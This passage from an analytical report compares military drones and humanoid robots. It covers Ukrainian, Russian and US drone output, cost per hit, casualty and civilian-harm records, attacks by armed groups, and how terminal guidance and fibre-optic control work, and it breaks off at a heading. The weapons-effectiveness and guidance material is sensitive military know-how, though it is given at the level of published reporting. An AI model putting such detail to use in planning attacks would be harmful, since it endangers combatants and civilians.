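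Both statements come from a government that needs foreign donors to believe in its industry, so contract figures are a useful check. *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* (Hodunova, 2026) reports that Ukraine's procurement agency signed drone contracts worth 333.6 billion hryvnias ($7.5 billion) in the first half of 2026, twice the total for the same period of 2025. FPV drones took the largest share. At $500 each, $7.5 billion would pay for 15 million drones, so not all of the money buys cheap ones.

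In October the ministry released new figures, which journalists reported differently. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) refers to production in its headline, but the ministry counted deliveries, which rose to 3.7 times their previous level, an increase of 270 percent. *Міноборони* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site h.ua, applies the same multiple to FPV deliveries alone. It also reports that the agency had already contracted for four times as many drones as in all of 2025, while FPV contracts were up by only 54 percent. If both figures count drones rather than money, most of the growth in contracts came from other types of drone. That would fit the defence minister's stated priorities, which include drones for hitting targets well behind the front.

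Russian output is harder to estimate. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, says that Russia and Ukraine build "many millions" of FPV drones a year, but the wording leaves unclear whether that figure is for each country or both combined. Launches give a rough idea of long-range drone production. Russia fired about 5,300 Shahed-type drones in October 2025, a yearly rate of about 64,000, though some may have come from stock.

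The United States is buying on a much smaller scale. Its main programme, Drone Dominance, runs competitions called Gauntlets, in which soldiers fly the competing drones and the Pentagon orders from the best performers. The December 2025 plan was to buy about 340,000 drones over two years for $1 billion. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) gives the goal as more than 200,000 by 2027, with about 30,000 ordered after the first competition and about 60,000 to come after the second. In June the Pentagon announced that the first 30,000 were "being delivered" (dpa-AFX, *War Department Buys 30000 Drones, Ordering 60,000 More*, 2026). In late August, Roblin found that the programme's own tracker listed 22,320 drones ordered and 13,440 delivered. Only three of the eleven companies had finished, although the schedule had allowed four and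 a half months. At its stated capacity of about 22,000 FPV drones a day, Ukraine could build 13,440 in about 15 hours.

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 vary widely. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports the market researcher IDC's count of nearly 25,000 worldwide. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) adds two lower counts, 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global and more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese firms alone shipped over 30,000. The highest figure, more than 40,000 from China, comes from a Chinese industry report that Tao and Zhang (2026) covered for the state-run Global Times in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*. The estimates probably differ partly because they define humanoids differently, for example in whether a two-armed torso on a wheeled base counts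 as one.

The three market researchers agree more closely about the past, as their growth rates all imply that roughly 5,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2025. Unitree sold 5,500 in all of 2025, according to China Money Network's *China’s Dominance in Humanoid Robot Shipments Propels Global Scale-Up* (2026), a repost from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Chinese makers accounted for about 95 percent of world shipments that year, according to Bank of America figures cited in Baptista's *From dance floor to war* (2026). TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) puts their share above 97 percent in the first half of 2026.

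Six months of the world's humanoid production equals little more than one day of Ukraine's FPV drone production capacity by IDC's count, and two days by the highest Chinese count. The drones are also weapons, whereas Baptista reviewed more than 100 Chinese military documents for Reuters and found no evidence of an armed humanoid in any operational Chinese unit.

Humanoid robots are hard to dismiss because shipments are growing quickly. If 50,000 ship in 2026 and shipments then grow fivefold every year, as IDC's figures would suggest, over 6 million would ship in 2029, which is close to Ukraine's current capacity for FPV drones. Growth from a tiny base rarely continues at that pace, and many early buyers were laboratories, schools and entertainment businesses, whose demand is limited. If shipments only double each year, 400,000 would ship in 2029, still eight times the 2026 figure.

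### Cost per hit

A $400 drone that destroys a $19 million helicopter makes a fine headline, but it leaves out all the drones that missed. Cost per hit includes them:

cost per hit = price of one weapon / hit rate

A $500 drone that hits 15 percent of the time needs an average of 6.7 launches per hit, so each hit costs about $3,300. If a $50 guidance module raised the hit rate to 75 percent, the average would fall to 1.3 launches and each hit would cost about $730. The module adds a tenth to the drone's price, so it breaks even if it raises the hit rate from 15 to 16.5 percent.

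The 75 percent success rate is optimistic. The makers of the TFL-1 claim two to four times as many successful strikes, which would raise the rate from 15 percent to between 30 and 60 percent, and Defence Matters notes that nobody has published independent test data. Velhan reports that about half of one brigade's first 20 strikes with the module succeeded. At 50 percent, a hit costs $1,100. With only 20 strikes, though, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent.

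The last column below divides a nominal humanoid price of $100,000 by the drone's cost per hit, giving the number of successful missions the robot would have to complete to match that cost.

| Drone | Price | Assumed hit rate | Cost per hit | Missions for a $100,000 humanoid to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPV, no guidance | $500 | 15% | $3,333 | 30 |
| FPV with module | $550 | 50% | $1,100 | 91 |
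| FPV with module | $550 | 75% | $733 | 136 |
| German-financed FPV | $2,060 | 75% | $2,747 | 36 |
| US drone, planned final price | $2,300 | 75% | $3,067 | 33 |
| US drone, planned first price | $5,000 | 75% | $6,667 | 15 |

Price matters as much as accuracy in determining the cost of a hit. The German-financed drone has to hit 62 percent of the time to match the cost per hit of the crude $500 drone, which usually misses. A $5,000 American drone costs more per hit than the crude one even if it never misses. Each hit with a $170,000 Switchblade that never misses costs as much as 232 hits with the cheap guided drone, although the Switchblade may well destroy targets that the smaller weapon only damages.

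The sum also leaves out most of what an army pays for, including a crew of several people, the scout drone that found the target, the radios and the explosive. Not every hit is a kill, either. The Pentagon's November competition is meant to correct for some of this. Faisal reports that it ranks entries by "cost per effect", starting from a unit price that includes the launcher, ground station and software.

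To complete 136 missions on average, a humanoid would need a better than 99 percent chance of surviving each one. If it had a one in ten chance of being lost each time, it would last about ten missions, and each mission would cost about $10,000 before repairs, batteries and operators. To match the guided drone's cost per mission at that loss rate, the robot's price would have to be about $7,300. The one in ten loss rate is an assumption, and the real rate would probably be higher for a robot that needs two hours to walk 10 km near the front.

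This arithmetic is fair only if the humanoid's job is to hit things that a drone could have hit. An army would probably buy one for jobs a drone can't do, like carrying a wounded soldier up a stairwell or holding a cellar overnight. For those jobs it should be compared with a soldier, a tracked robot or a robot dog, and if the alternative is a soldier, $100,000 may look cheap. Dennis Hong, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Baptista that a robot can become "expendable" if losing it saves a human life. But Juo-Min Chou of Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research said that four-legged, tracked or wheeled robots would generally be cheaper for simple scouting and supply work. So the case for a humanoid rests on a fairly narrow set of tasks, mostly indoors, and the number of missions it needs to justify its price depends on how often those tasks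 come up.

### Shared parts

Drones and humanoids draw on many of the same industries. Both use brushless electric motors with rare-earth magnets, lithium batteries, small cameras, and chips that control the motors and process images. The finished parts are less alike. A drone's motor spins fast and drives a propeller directly, while a humanoid's joint must turn slowly and with more force, so it usually has gears and sensors that measure position and force.

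China dominates the supply chains for both humanoid robots and drones. China Money Network reports that Chinese firms make more than 90 percent of the key parts in the country's humanoids, and Roblin attributes the low price of Russian and Ukrainian drones to mass-produced Chinese components. American law bars the US military from using such parts. Roblin blames the late American deliveries mainly on a shortage of permitted motors, batteries, sensors, chips and navigation systems.

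A humanoid boom probably won't make weapons cheaper soon. Ukraine's FPV drones, at eight million quadcopters a year, need 32 million motors. Building 50,000 humanoids a year would take about 1.5 million, assuming 29 powered joints each, as on the G1. The joint motors are bigger, but at present the production of drones, electric bikes and phones lowers the price of humanoids more than the reverse. That could change at around a million humanoids a year, when they would need about as many motors as Ukraine's FPV drones. Humanoid production would reach that level in 2028 if it grew fivefold each year, or in the early 2030s if it doubled each year.

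Even if a boom in humanoid robots made shared parts cheaper, FPV drones might gain little, since they are already cheap. Ground robots and robot dogs would probably gain more, because their geared drives, arms and gun mounts resemble a humanoid's joints. In the short run, a boom could raise prices instead if robot and drone factories compete for the same magnets and chips. Any savings would go first to buyers who are free to use Chinese parts, including Russia, Ukraine, China itself and armed groups that buy on the open market.

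### What a price leaves out

At the World Humanoid Robot Games in China in August 2026, robots boxed and danced, and some ran 100 metres faster than Usain Bolt. They also stumbled a lot. Baptista reports that humanoids remain unreliable outside controlled demonstrations. A $5,900 robot that dances well may be too weak to carry a useful load, and a buyer cannot tell from the price whether its joints can withstand rain and grit or how long its motors can work before they overheat. The $7,300 at which a humanoid might match a guided drone is therefore misleading. Humanoids already sell for less than that, but the cheap ones are small, and nothing suggests they could do the missions in the calculation.

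Cheap drones may also be unreliable. In the first American competition, only 24 percent of the drones flew 10 kilometres. In the second, all 11 models the Pentagon tested at long distance reached 15 kilometres, and Harper quotes officials who call the new drones cheaper and more capable. Some of the drones delivered from the first round may have faults. In late August the tracker listed every drone from three suppliers as "pending inspection", which Roblin says could mean problems with components or just slow paperwork.

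## Records of deaths, injuries and strikes

Drones cause most military casualties in Ukraine, but estimates of their share range from 60 to about 90 percent. The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things, and nearly all come from Ukraine or its supporters.

### Drones' share of casualties

In January 2026 the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine attributed 60 percent of the Russian army's losses to FPV drones. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, one of the country's intelligence services, attributes 70 to 80 percent of killed and wounded soldiers in both armies to "various types of drones". It does not explain how the bureau arrived at that range.

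The two figures are compatible because FPV drones are only one type of drone. Both sides also use loitering munitions and reusable drones that drop explosives. If those caused another 10 to 20 percent of Russian losses, the total would match the Latvian range. The Ukrainian council's "losses" may also include vehicles and guns, whereas the Latvian figure covers only people.

Other estimates are around 80 percent. Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) cites an estimate by the French Institute of International Relations, a think tank, that drones' share of casualties rose from under 10 percent in 2022 to as much as 80 percent in 2025. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026) gives around 80 percent for small drones carrying explosives. These estimates may well rely on the same Ukrainian statements,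 so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Hodunova reports the Ukrainian Defence Ministry's statement that drones strike around 90 percent of Russian targets. This figure counts targets rather than casualties. The targets include vehicles, air defence systems, command posts and other drones, so a drone that destroys an empty lorry raises the share without hurting anyone.

The share of casualties attributed to drones also depends on what counts as a death by drone. The Latvian bureau notes that armies use drones for reconnaissance and to correct artillery fire. If a scout drone finds a group of soldiers and a shell kills them, most people would attribute the deaths to artillery, though the shell might have missed without the drone. A soldier may also be wounded by a mine, a shell and a drone in the same afternoon.

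Drones also kill by delaying the evacuation of the wounded. Colonel Viacheslav Kurinnyi, the chief doctor at a military hospital in Kharkiv, told Reuters that the threat to vehicles had pushed the average evacuation time beyond three days. The hospital once received a soldier who had worn a tourniquet for more than two months. If a man with a shell wound bleeds to death because drones keep vehicles from reaching him, a tally by weapon would probably count him as an artillery death, even though drones were partly responsible.

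### How Ukraine counts strikes

Ukraine bases its official strike figures on video. Units upload footage of their strikes to DELTA, the military's combat management system. Brave1, the government's defence technology agency, then checks the footage. Under a programme called ePoints, verified strikes earn units points that they can exchange for drones and other equipment. *Ukraine Sets New Record With Over 51,000 Verified Strikes Against Russian Troops*, published by the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, says that the programme counts only strikes with video evidence.

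This is a stricter standard than most armies have applied to their own claims, but it still has weaknesses. Points give units a reason to film and upload everything, so part of any rise in recorded strikes may come from better record-keeping. Two drones that hit the same vehicle an hour apart may be recorded as two strikes. Footage can show that a man fell, but often not whether he died or how badly he was hurt.

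Hodunova reports that Ukrainian drones made 105,800 successful strikes in January 2026 and 200,218 in June, an increase of 89 percent. By 17 July the ministry's total for the year had passed one million. That total is consistent with the monthly figures, since a steady rise from January to June would give about 918,000 strikes, and two and a half weeks at June's rate would add about 110,000.

The ministry also said that drones had killed or seriously wounded 193,500 Russian soldiers since the start of the year. That is about one soldier for every five strikes, because most strikes hit equipment, vehicles or other drones.

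Comparing these figures with production gives a rough idea of the harm done per drone. At President Zelensky's claimed rate of 10 million drones a year, Ukraine builds about 830,000 a month, so June's total was one strike for every four drones built. This is not a hit rate, because a reusable bomber can strike many times and a scout drone may never strike. On the same basis, Ukraine builds 26 to 28 drones for each Russian soldier that its drones kill or seriously wound. The average small drone hurts nobody, and the danger comes from the quantity. A soldier who shoots down drones for Ukraine's 93rd Mechanised Brigade told Reuters of once seeing 54 of them attack a single target within an hour.

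### Checking the Ukrainian figures

Taken together, the ministry's figures would put drones' share of Russian casualties at 85 to 92 percent, well above the estimates for 2025. The ministry's drone total averages 30,000 to 32,000 a month, depending on whether it runs to the end of June or to mid-July. The Kyiv Independent reported that the defence minister at the time, Mykhailo Fedorov, said 35,203 Russian soldiers were "eliminated or seriously wounded" in April. He did not limit that figure to drones.

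The share may have risen that fast, but any count that relies on video will favour drones because drones, unlike shells, carry cameras. If the April total includes only filmed casualties, drones' share of it will be too high.

According to UNITED24 Media, Ukraine estimated Russian personnel losses in November at more than 68,000 from combat reports and intelligence data, and had video of just over 51,000 strikes on personnel, or about 75 percent of that total. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Military Losses Hit All-Time Monthly High as Ukraine Reports Over 49,000* (2026) gives a General Staff total of 49,040 for October. Verified strikes rose 23 percent from October to November, which implies about 41,500 in October, or 85 percent of that month's total. If the two totals are comparable, reported losses grew much faster than verified strikes. Neither percentage measures the share of losses caused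 by drones, because the count of strikes on personnel isn't limited to drones.

The Latvian report offers a check on the Ukrainian ministry's figures, but only a partly independent one, because Latvia supports Ukraine and may rely partly on Ukrainian intelligence. The report puts Russia's killed and seriously wounded in 2025 at over 25,000 a month. If drones caused 70 to 80 percent of 25,000 casualties, they caused 17,500 to 20,000 a month. The ministry's figure for drones in 2026 is at least 50 percent higher. Heavier fighting or generous counting could explain much of the difference.

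The Russian outlet Mediazona and the BBC's Russian service compile the best-known independent count of Russian dead, a list of names drawn from obituaries and other public records. The list is useful for checking the scale of Russian deaths, but it doesn't sort them by weapon or include the wounded.

Hospital records could test the drone share directly, since surgeons are not awarded points for strikes. But fragments from a small bomb look much the same whether a drone or a mortar delivered it, so doctors often have to rely on what the patient or his comrades remember. Hospitals also see only people who survive long enough to arrive, and a three-day evacuation changes which of the wounded reach them alive.

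Drones very probably cause well over half of military casualties in Ukraine, and 70 to 80 percent is a reasonable estimate for 2025. The evidence for a precise figure is poor, and it is worse for Ukrainian casualties because most public strike counts cover Russian losses.

### Long-range drones

One-way attack drones such as the Shahed make up a small part of the kamikaze drones Russia uses against Ukraine. *Russia uses 8,836 kamikaze drones against Ukraine in 24 hours* (Katola, 2026) gives that count for a day in early December and a count of more than 10,000 for a day in October. Russia launched about 214 long-range drones a day in November, which would be only 2 or 3 percent of either count. But these drones carry much larger explosives and reach cities that an FPV drone can't.

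The best monthly series for 2025 is in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026), written for the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington. The series uses official Ukrainian figures and covers both armed drones and the cheap decoys that Russia sends with them.

| Month, 2025 | Launched | Hits | Hits as share of launches |
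|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2,629 | 90 | 3.4% |
| February | 3,904 | 102 | 2.6% |
| March | 4,198 | 377 | 9.0% |
| April | 2,422 | 379 | 15.6% |
| May | 4,003 | 714 | 17.8% |
| June | 5,438 | 760 | 14.0% |
| July | 6,297 | 723 | 11.5% |
| August | 4,128 | 680 | 16.5% |
| September | 5,643 | 737 | 13.1% |
| October | 5,298 | 989 | 18.7% |
| November | 5,447 | 826 | 15.2% |
| December | 5,131 | 886 | 17.3% |
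| Year | 54,538 | 7,263 | 13.3% |

Launches roughly doubled over the year, while hits rose almost tenfold. Anokhin estimates that about 59 percent of the drones were armed, which would put the hit rate for armed drones at around 23 percent over the year. CSIS's *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October* reports that launches levelled off at about 5,000 a month from May 2025, with hit rates of 15 to 20 percent.

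In every month of Anokhin's table, hits and interceptions add up exactly to launches, with no separate count of drones that crashed or got lost. One of the columns was therefore probably calculated from the others, and a "hit" may mean only that the defenders didn't stop the drone.

After the plateau, Russian launches reached a new peak of 6,583 drones in April 2026, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine*. Of these, 4,335 were armed, 41 percent more than in December. Russia launched 1,567 drones in a single attack on 13 and 14 May. The Ukrainian Air Force said that it had shot down or suppressed 94 percent of them, according to the Kyiv Independent.

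The most recent monthly count comes from a blog that adds up the Ukrainian Air Force's daily statements. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) gives 6,421 long-range drones for November, up from about 5,980 in October. Ukraine shot down 82 percent, leaving about 1,140. It shot down 73 percent of the roughly 2,800 jet-powered drones and 89 percent of the rest. The post contains errors, such as listing more missiles shot down than launched, so these rates are approximate.

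*Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November* (Myronyshena, 2026) reports a forecast that Ukraine's prime minister gave in mid-November. Owl Insight counted fewer than half that many jet-powered drones, but almost exactly 6,500 drones of all types. Either the forecast was much too high or a forecast for all types was misreported as one for jets alone.

The only systematic figures on Ukrainian drones flying into Russia are the Russian Defence Ministry's claims of how many it has shot down. *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026), a tally of those claims by the Russian newspaper Kommersant, gives more than 122,000 for 2026 so far, with a record 19,000 in October and 15,800 in November. The ministry doesn't publish launches or hits, so nobody can calculate a success rate. Owl Insight considers the claims heavily manipulated, and they may include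 small drones brought down near the border. If at least half of the claimed shootdowns are real, Ukraine sends more drones into Russia than Russia sends into Ukraine.

### Civilians

The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine counts only civilian casualties that it has verified, so its totals are minimums. It is the strongest source on this subject because it belongs to neither army. It counts casualties from short-range drones, which include FPV drones and drones that drop explosives, separately from those caused by "long-range weapons", a category that combines missiles with Shahed-type drones.

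Short-range drones have become much more dangerous to civilians. Global Issues' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025) gives the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's total from the full-scale invasion in February 2022 to April 2025. Reuters' *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (2026) compares the civilian toll in the first halves of 2025 and 2026. The monthly figures come from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), which runs the mission, in *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) for May, the June edition, and the mission's edition for October (2026).

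| Period | Civilians killed by short-range drones | Civilians injured |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 to April 2025 | 395 | 2,635 |
| January to June 2025 | 218 | 1,511 |
| January to June 2026 | 418 | 2,437 |
| May 2026 | 64 | 539 |
| June 2026 | 89 | 588 |
| October 2026 | 68 | 380 |

These drones killed more civilians in the first half of 2026 than in the first three years and two months of the invasion. June was the worst month on record. Danielle Bell, head of the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, said many people from frontline communities describe feeling "hunted" while shopping for food, cycling or walking a dog (*Civilian Casualties Soar in Ukraine in the First Half of 2026*, 2026).

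Even so, short-range drones cause a smaller share of civilian casualties than of military ones. They caused about 30 percent of civilian deaths and injuries in the first half of 2026 and 19 percent in October. That month, missiles and long-range drones together caused 55 percent. Glide bombs, which aircraft release from a distance, caused 18 percent but killed 92 people, more than short-range drones did. About one in five people harmed by glide bombs died, compared with one in seven harmed by short-range drones.

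A single bombing can kill more people than a month of drone attacks. On 2 November several bombs hit a school in Komyshuvakha, in south-eastern Ukraine, where people had gathered to receive aid. Ukrainian authorities reported 72 deaths, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026). The mission has so far confirmed that dozens of the dead were civilians.

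The UN summaries do not show the Shahed's civilian toll separately, because their long-range category also includes ballistic and cruise missiles. Individual cases show the harm one drone can do. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Strike Tears Through Dnipro Train Platform, Killing 14 Civilians* describes a jet-powered drone that hit passengers boarding a train in autumn 2026. The strike also injured ten people.

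Casualty counts also leave out the slower harm from attacks on power and heating, since a person who dies in an unheated flat will probably not appear in any table of deaths by weapon. The UN mission reports that large missile and drone attacks in October forced rolling blackouts across Ukraine. That month, *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity through attacks on Ukraine's energy infrastructure* (2026), from the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, classed the continuous attacks on the energy system as "other inhumane acts", a category of crimes against humanity.

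The same commission, an independent body set up by the UN Human Rights Council, has investigated the drone attacks around Kherson in the most detail. The city lies on the right bank of the Dnipro, opposite Russian forces. The UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine's *UN Commission concludes that Russian armed forces' drone attacks against civilians* (2025) found in May 2025 that attacks since July 2024, along more than 100 kilometres of the river, amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. It called them widespread, systematic and part of a coordinated state policy. JURIST's *UN investigators*, a legal news report on the findings, says the attacks killed roughly 150 civilians.

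By October 2025 the area under attack had grown to more than 300 kilometres of the riverbank, across three regions. *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity targeting civilian population through drone attacks* (2025), from the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, added the crime of forcible transfer because the attacks had driven thousands of people from their homes. The targets included houses, medical buildings, ambulances and fire crews. The commission identified the drone units involved, which all belonged to one Russian group of forces under a central command. It found that they had targeted civilians intentionally, so these were crimes by drone crews, not failures of autonomous targeting.

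In June 2026, attacks with weapons of all kinds killed 18 civilians and injured 236 in the Kherson region. In October they killed 6 and injured 105. The UN mission links the drop partly to a temporary local ceasefire near Oleshky, across the river from Kherson city. During the ceasefire, the mission recorded no civilian casualties from attacks in the region, although mines continued to hurt people.

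Evidence about Ukrainian drone attacks on civilians is much thinner. Of the short-range drone casualties up to April 2025, 11 percent occurred in Russian-occupied territory. Russian authorities reported 250 civilians killed and 1,596 injured on Russian territory in the first half of 2026, but the UN's account does not break these figures down by weapon. The UN mission cannot verify most such reports because it lacks access. The commission also examined Russian allegations that Ukrainian drones had attacked civilians in occupied areas, but it could not reach a conclusion because it had no access to the territory, feared for the safety of witnesses, and Russia did not answer its questions.

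### The Iran war and Sudan

Drones also played a large part in the Iran war of 2026. The Kyiv Independent reported that Iranian Shahed drones did more than a billion dollars' worth of damage to American facilities in the Gulf, and that by March Ukraine had sent over 200 drone pilots there to help shoot them down. The threat from one-way attack drones therefore extends beyond Ukraine, and they can do serious harm even to a wealthy military with advanced air defences. But the dollar figure doesn't measure how many people the drones killed, and Iran also fired missiles.

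Some of the deadliest individual drone attacks on civilians have happened in Sudan, where the army has been at war with the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, since April 2023. In September 2025 a drone strike on a mosque in El Fasher killed roughly 70 people. In December 2025 strikes on Kalogi, in South Kordofan, hit a kindergarten and a hospital, and the World Health Organization put the death toll at 114, including 63 children. Sudanese officials blamed the Rapid Support Forces for both attacks.

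The Sudanese cases only partly support the claim about small, cheap drones. Both sides also use larger drones that launch bombs or missiles and return to base. These cost far more than FPV drones and usually come from a foreign state. Press reports often don't specify the type of drone.

### Armed groups and criminals

The Institute for Economics and Peace, which publishes the annual Global Peace Index, counted about 90 armed groups that carried out at least one drone attack in 2023, up from fewer than ten in 2018. Myanmar, where dozens of local militias are fighting the army, probably accounts for many of them. The count relies on reported incidents, gives a group that attacked once the same weight as one that attacks every week, and predates three years of rapid growth in drone production.

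Some well-documented incidents give a sense of the range of harm:

- In October 2016 a drone belonging to Islamic State exploded in northern Iraq, killing two Kurdish fighters and wounding two French soldiers.
- In August 2018 two drones carrying explosives went off near President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela during a speech in Caracas. The government said that seven soldiers were hurt.
- In October 2023 drones attacked a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs, Syria. The health ministry put the dead at 89, and no group claimed responsibility.
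- In January 2024 a drone that the United States attributed to an Iran-backed militia killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan.
- In August 2025 an attack involving a drone brought down a police helicopter in Antioquia, Colombia, and killed at least 12 officers. The government blamed a faction of the former FARC guerrillas.

For several years, Mexican cartels have dropped explosives from drones on rivals, soldiers and villages. In 2024 the Mexican army acknowledged that these attacks had killed some of its soldiers.

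These cases show that an armed group can kill with a drone without having an air force. They don't show how likely an attack is to succeed, because failed attacks get less coverage and some never become public. There is also a large gap between armed groups and armies. The attack in Homs was exceptional, and most of the others killed fewer people than drones kill in an hour or two of the war in Ukraine. The militia attack in Jordan suggests that the gap is smaller for groups with a state supplier.

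### The record for humanoid robots

None of the casualty records above attributes a death or injury to a humanoid robot. The UN's monthly summaries for Ukraine list missiles, drones, glide bombs, artillery, and mines and other explosive remnants. Ukraine's Defence Ministry lists ground robots among the Russian targets its drones destroy, but Hodunova's account of the list mentions no humanoids. Baptista's review of Chinese military documents is consistent with this, though it covered equipment, not casualties.

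This check covers one war closely and a few others only through their best-known incidents. It could have missed an isolated case elsewhere, or a trial injury that an army or manufacturer did not disclose. A first confirmed killing by a humanoid in combat would be major news, so an unreported case is unlikely. Even several hundred unreported casualties would not change the comparison much, because the Ukrainian ministry's figures for the first half of 2026 average about 1,000 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded by drones every day.

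## How autonomous the drones are

People piloted almost all of the drones that caused these casualties. But since 2024 a growing number of drones have carried software that can fly the last few hundred metres by itself, and in 2026 Ukrainian investigators reported Russian drones that pick their own targets. Automating the approach makes a hit more likely, but letting the software pick the target may not.

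### How a terminal guidance attack runs

An attack with terminal guidance starts like any other FPV attack, with a pilot flying the drone by radio towards an area where a scout drone has usually already spotted something. When the target comes into view, the pilot marks it, and a box appears around it on the screen. From then on, a small computer on the drone finds the target in each new video frame and steers to keep it in the centre of the picture, even if the radio link fails. A March 2025 CSIS study describes a module from The Fourth Law in which one algorithm follows the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline as it moves.

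The principle of target tracking isn't new. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, which seems to date from late 2025, compares it to the focus tracking on any decent camera. Simple trackers follow a patch of pixels and can lose a truck when it drives into shadow. Newer ones recognise the truck as an object, so they can keep tracking it as it passes behind a line of trees.

A person still finds the target, decides that it is worth attacking and marks it. The pilot can make small corrections until the link is lost, after which nobody can call the attack off. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones*, based on an interview with Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, says the software flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres. At 100 km/h that takes 4 to 36 seconds, and in 36 seconds a car could pull up beside the target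 or a soldier could surrender.

Some long-range drones fly themselves for part of the route but rely mostly on a pilot near the target. CSIS reported that Ukraine's Lyutyi, which flies more than 1,000 km to hit Russian oil refineries, could cover parts of its route autonomously, but that a person flew most of the final approach manually. It is therefore hard to tell from the label "AI drone" whether a person or software is in control at the moment of impact.

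Terminal guidance also lowers the skill an attack requires. Flying an ordinary FPV drone takes many hours of practice, but soldiers can learn to use the guidance software in 30 minutes to a day. This could matter to armed groups as much as to armies, because good pilots are harder to find than $70 guidance modules.

### Jamming and the cable

Radio jamming is the main reason both armies wanted this software. A jammer drowns out the drone's link to its pilot with noise on the same frequencies. The link tends to be worst near the target, because hills and buildings come between the descending drone and its pilot, and because armies put small jammers around the equipment they most want to protect. According to CSIS, Ukraine's jammers frequently disrupt its own drones. With terminal guidance, the pilot needs the link only until he has marked the target.

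Fibre-optic cable protects drones from jamming without any autonomy. The drone unspools a thin glass fibre that carries the video and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio link to jam. In CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), a record of a May 2025 event, Bondar called AI "really hard" and the cable a much simpler solution. She said the connection was better than radio, and that manufacturers claimed ranges of 40 to 50 km. The spool is heavy, so the drone can carry less.

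Armies have used wire-guided munitions for decades. Russian fibre-optic drones began causing Ukraine serious trouble in mid-2024, according to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. The paper reports that both armies turned to cable after running into problems with machine vision, and that Ukraine was racing to catch up with Russian production.

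A pilot who controls a drone through a cable can see the target until impact and can still turn away, so this option keeps the most human control. But every drone still needs its own pilot, which gives an army short of soldiers a reason to want autonomy even where nobody is jamming. Ukrainian officials told CSIS that their central aim was to take soldiers out of direct combat, and software is one way to do that.

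### Where the hit rates come from

The best-known evidence for terminal guidance is the CSIS finding that it raises the hit rate from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Bondar got these figures from interviews, and several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that they were correct. The study reports no trial, number of launches or exact definition of a hit, and some of the people she interviewed sell the technology. It also says that guided drones need one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine, but this may be the same estimate restated, since one hit in eight or nine attempts is a hit rate of about 12 percent.

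| Source of the figure | What it covers | Piloted | With guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Interviews with soldiers, officials and companies | 10–20%; skilled pilots 30–50% | 70–80% |
| The Fourth Law's founder, in the Kyiv Independent | Preliminary results from one brigade (seller) | 20% | 80% |
| Velhan, summarising Le Monde | One brigade's first 20 strikes with The Fourth Law's module | Not given | About 50% |
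| Jakub Jajcay | His own team's flights over six months | 43%; 20–30% with declined missions | Not used |

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded The Fourth Law and sells the module, gave the Kyiv Independent the highest of these figures. The result for the first 20 strikes with the module was much lower. New crews may have still been learning, or the later brigade may have had easier targets.

Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who flew with a Ukrainian FPV team from late 2024 to early 2025, published a count of its flights in the American defence magazine War on the Rocks in 2025. About 43 percent of the flights reached the intended target and exploded. The rate fell to between 20 and 30 percent when he included missions the team had declined because of weather, faults or interference. He said that something else, such as a mortar, had already hit most of the targets. The figures come from a single team,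 but Jajcay counted the flights himself and had no product to sell.

His count suggests that the gain from guidance depends heavily on how skilled the pilot already was. A pilot who already hits 40 percent of the time would not quite double that rate by reaching 75 percent. CSIS reports a "three to four times" improvement, but that fits only the top of its range for unguided drones, since going from 10 percent to 70 percent would be a sevenfold rise.

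It is also unclear whether the guided rate counts every drone launched or only those that got close enough to lock on. If, for example, 60 percent of drones get close enough for the pilot to mark a target and 75 percent of those hit, the rate per launch is 45 percent, close to Velhan's figure. A Ukrainian manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War said that getting quadcopters within range of a target was one of the main difficulties.

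Some estimates of the overall effect are too high. Breaking Defense reports Bondar's estimate that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, and calculates that this would mean "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". But if half of two million drones become three or four times as accurate, total hits rise only by a factor of 2 to 2.5. That would still be a large increase for a module that costs less than $100, and it explains why both armies kept working on the software despite early failures.

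### What changed after mid-2025

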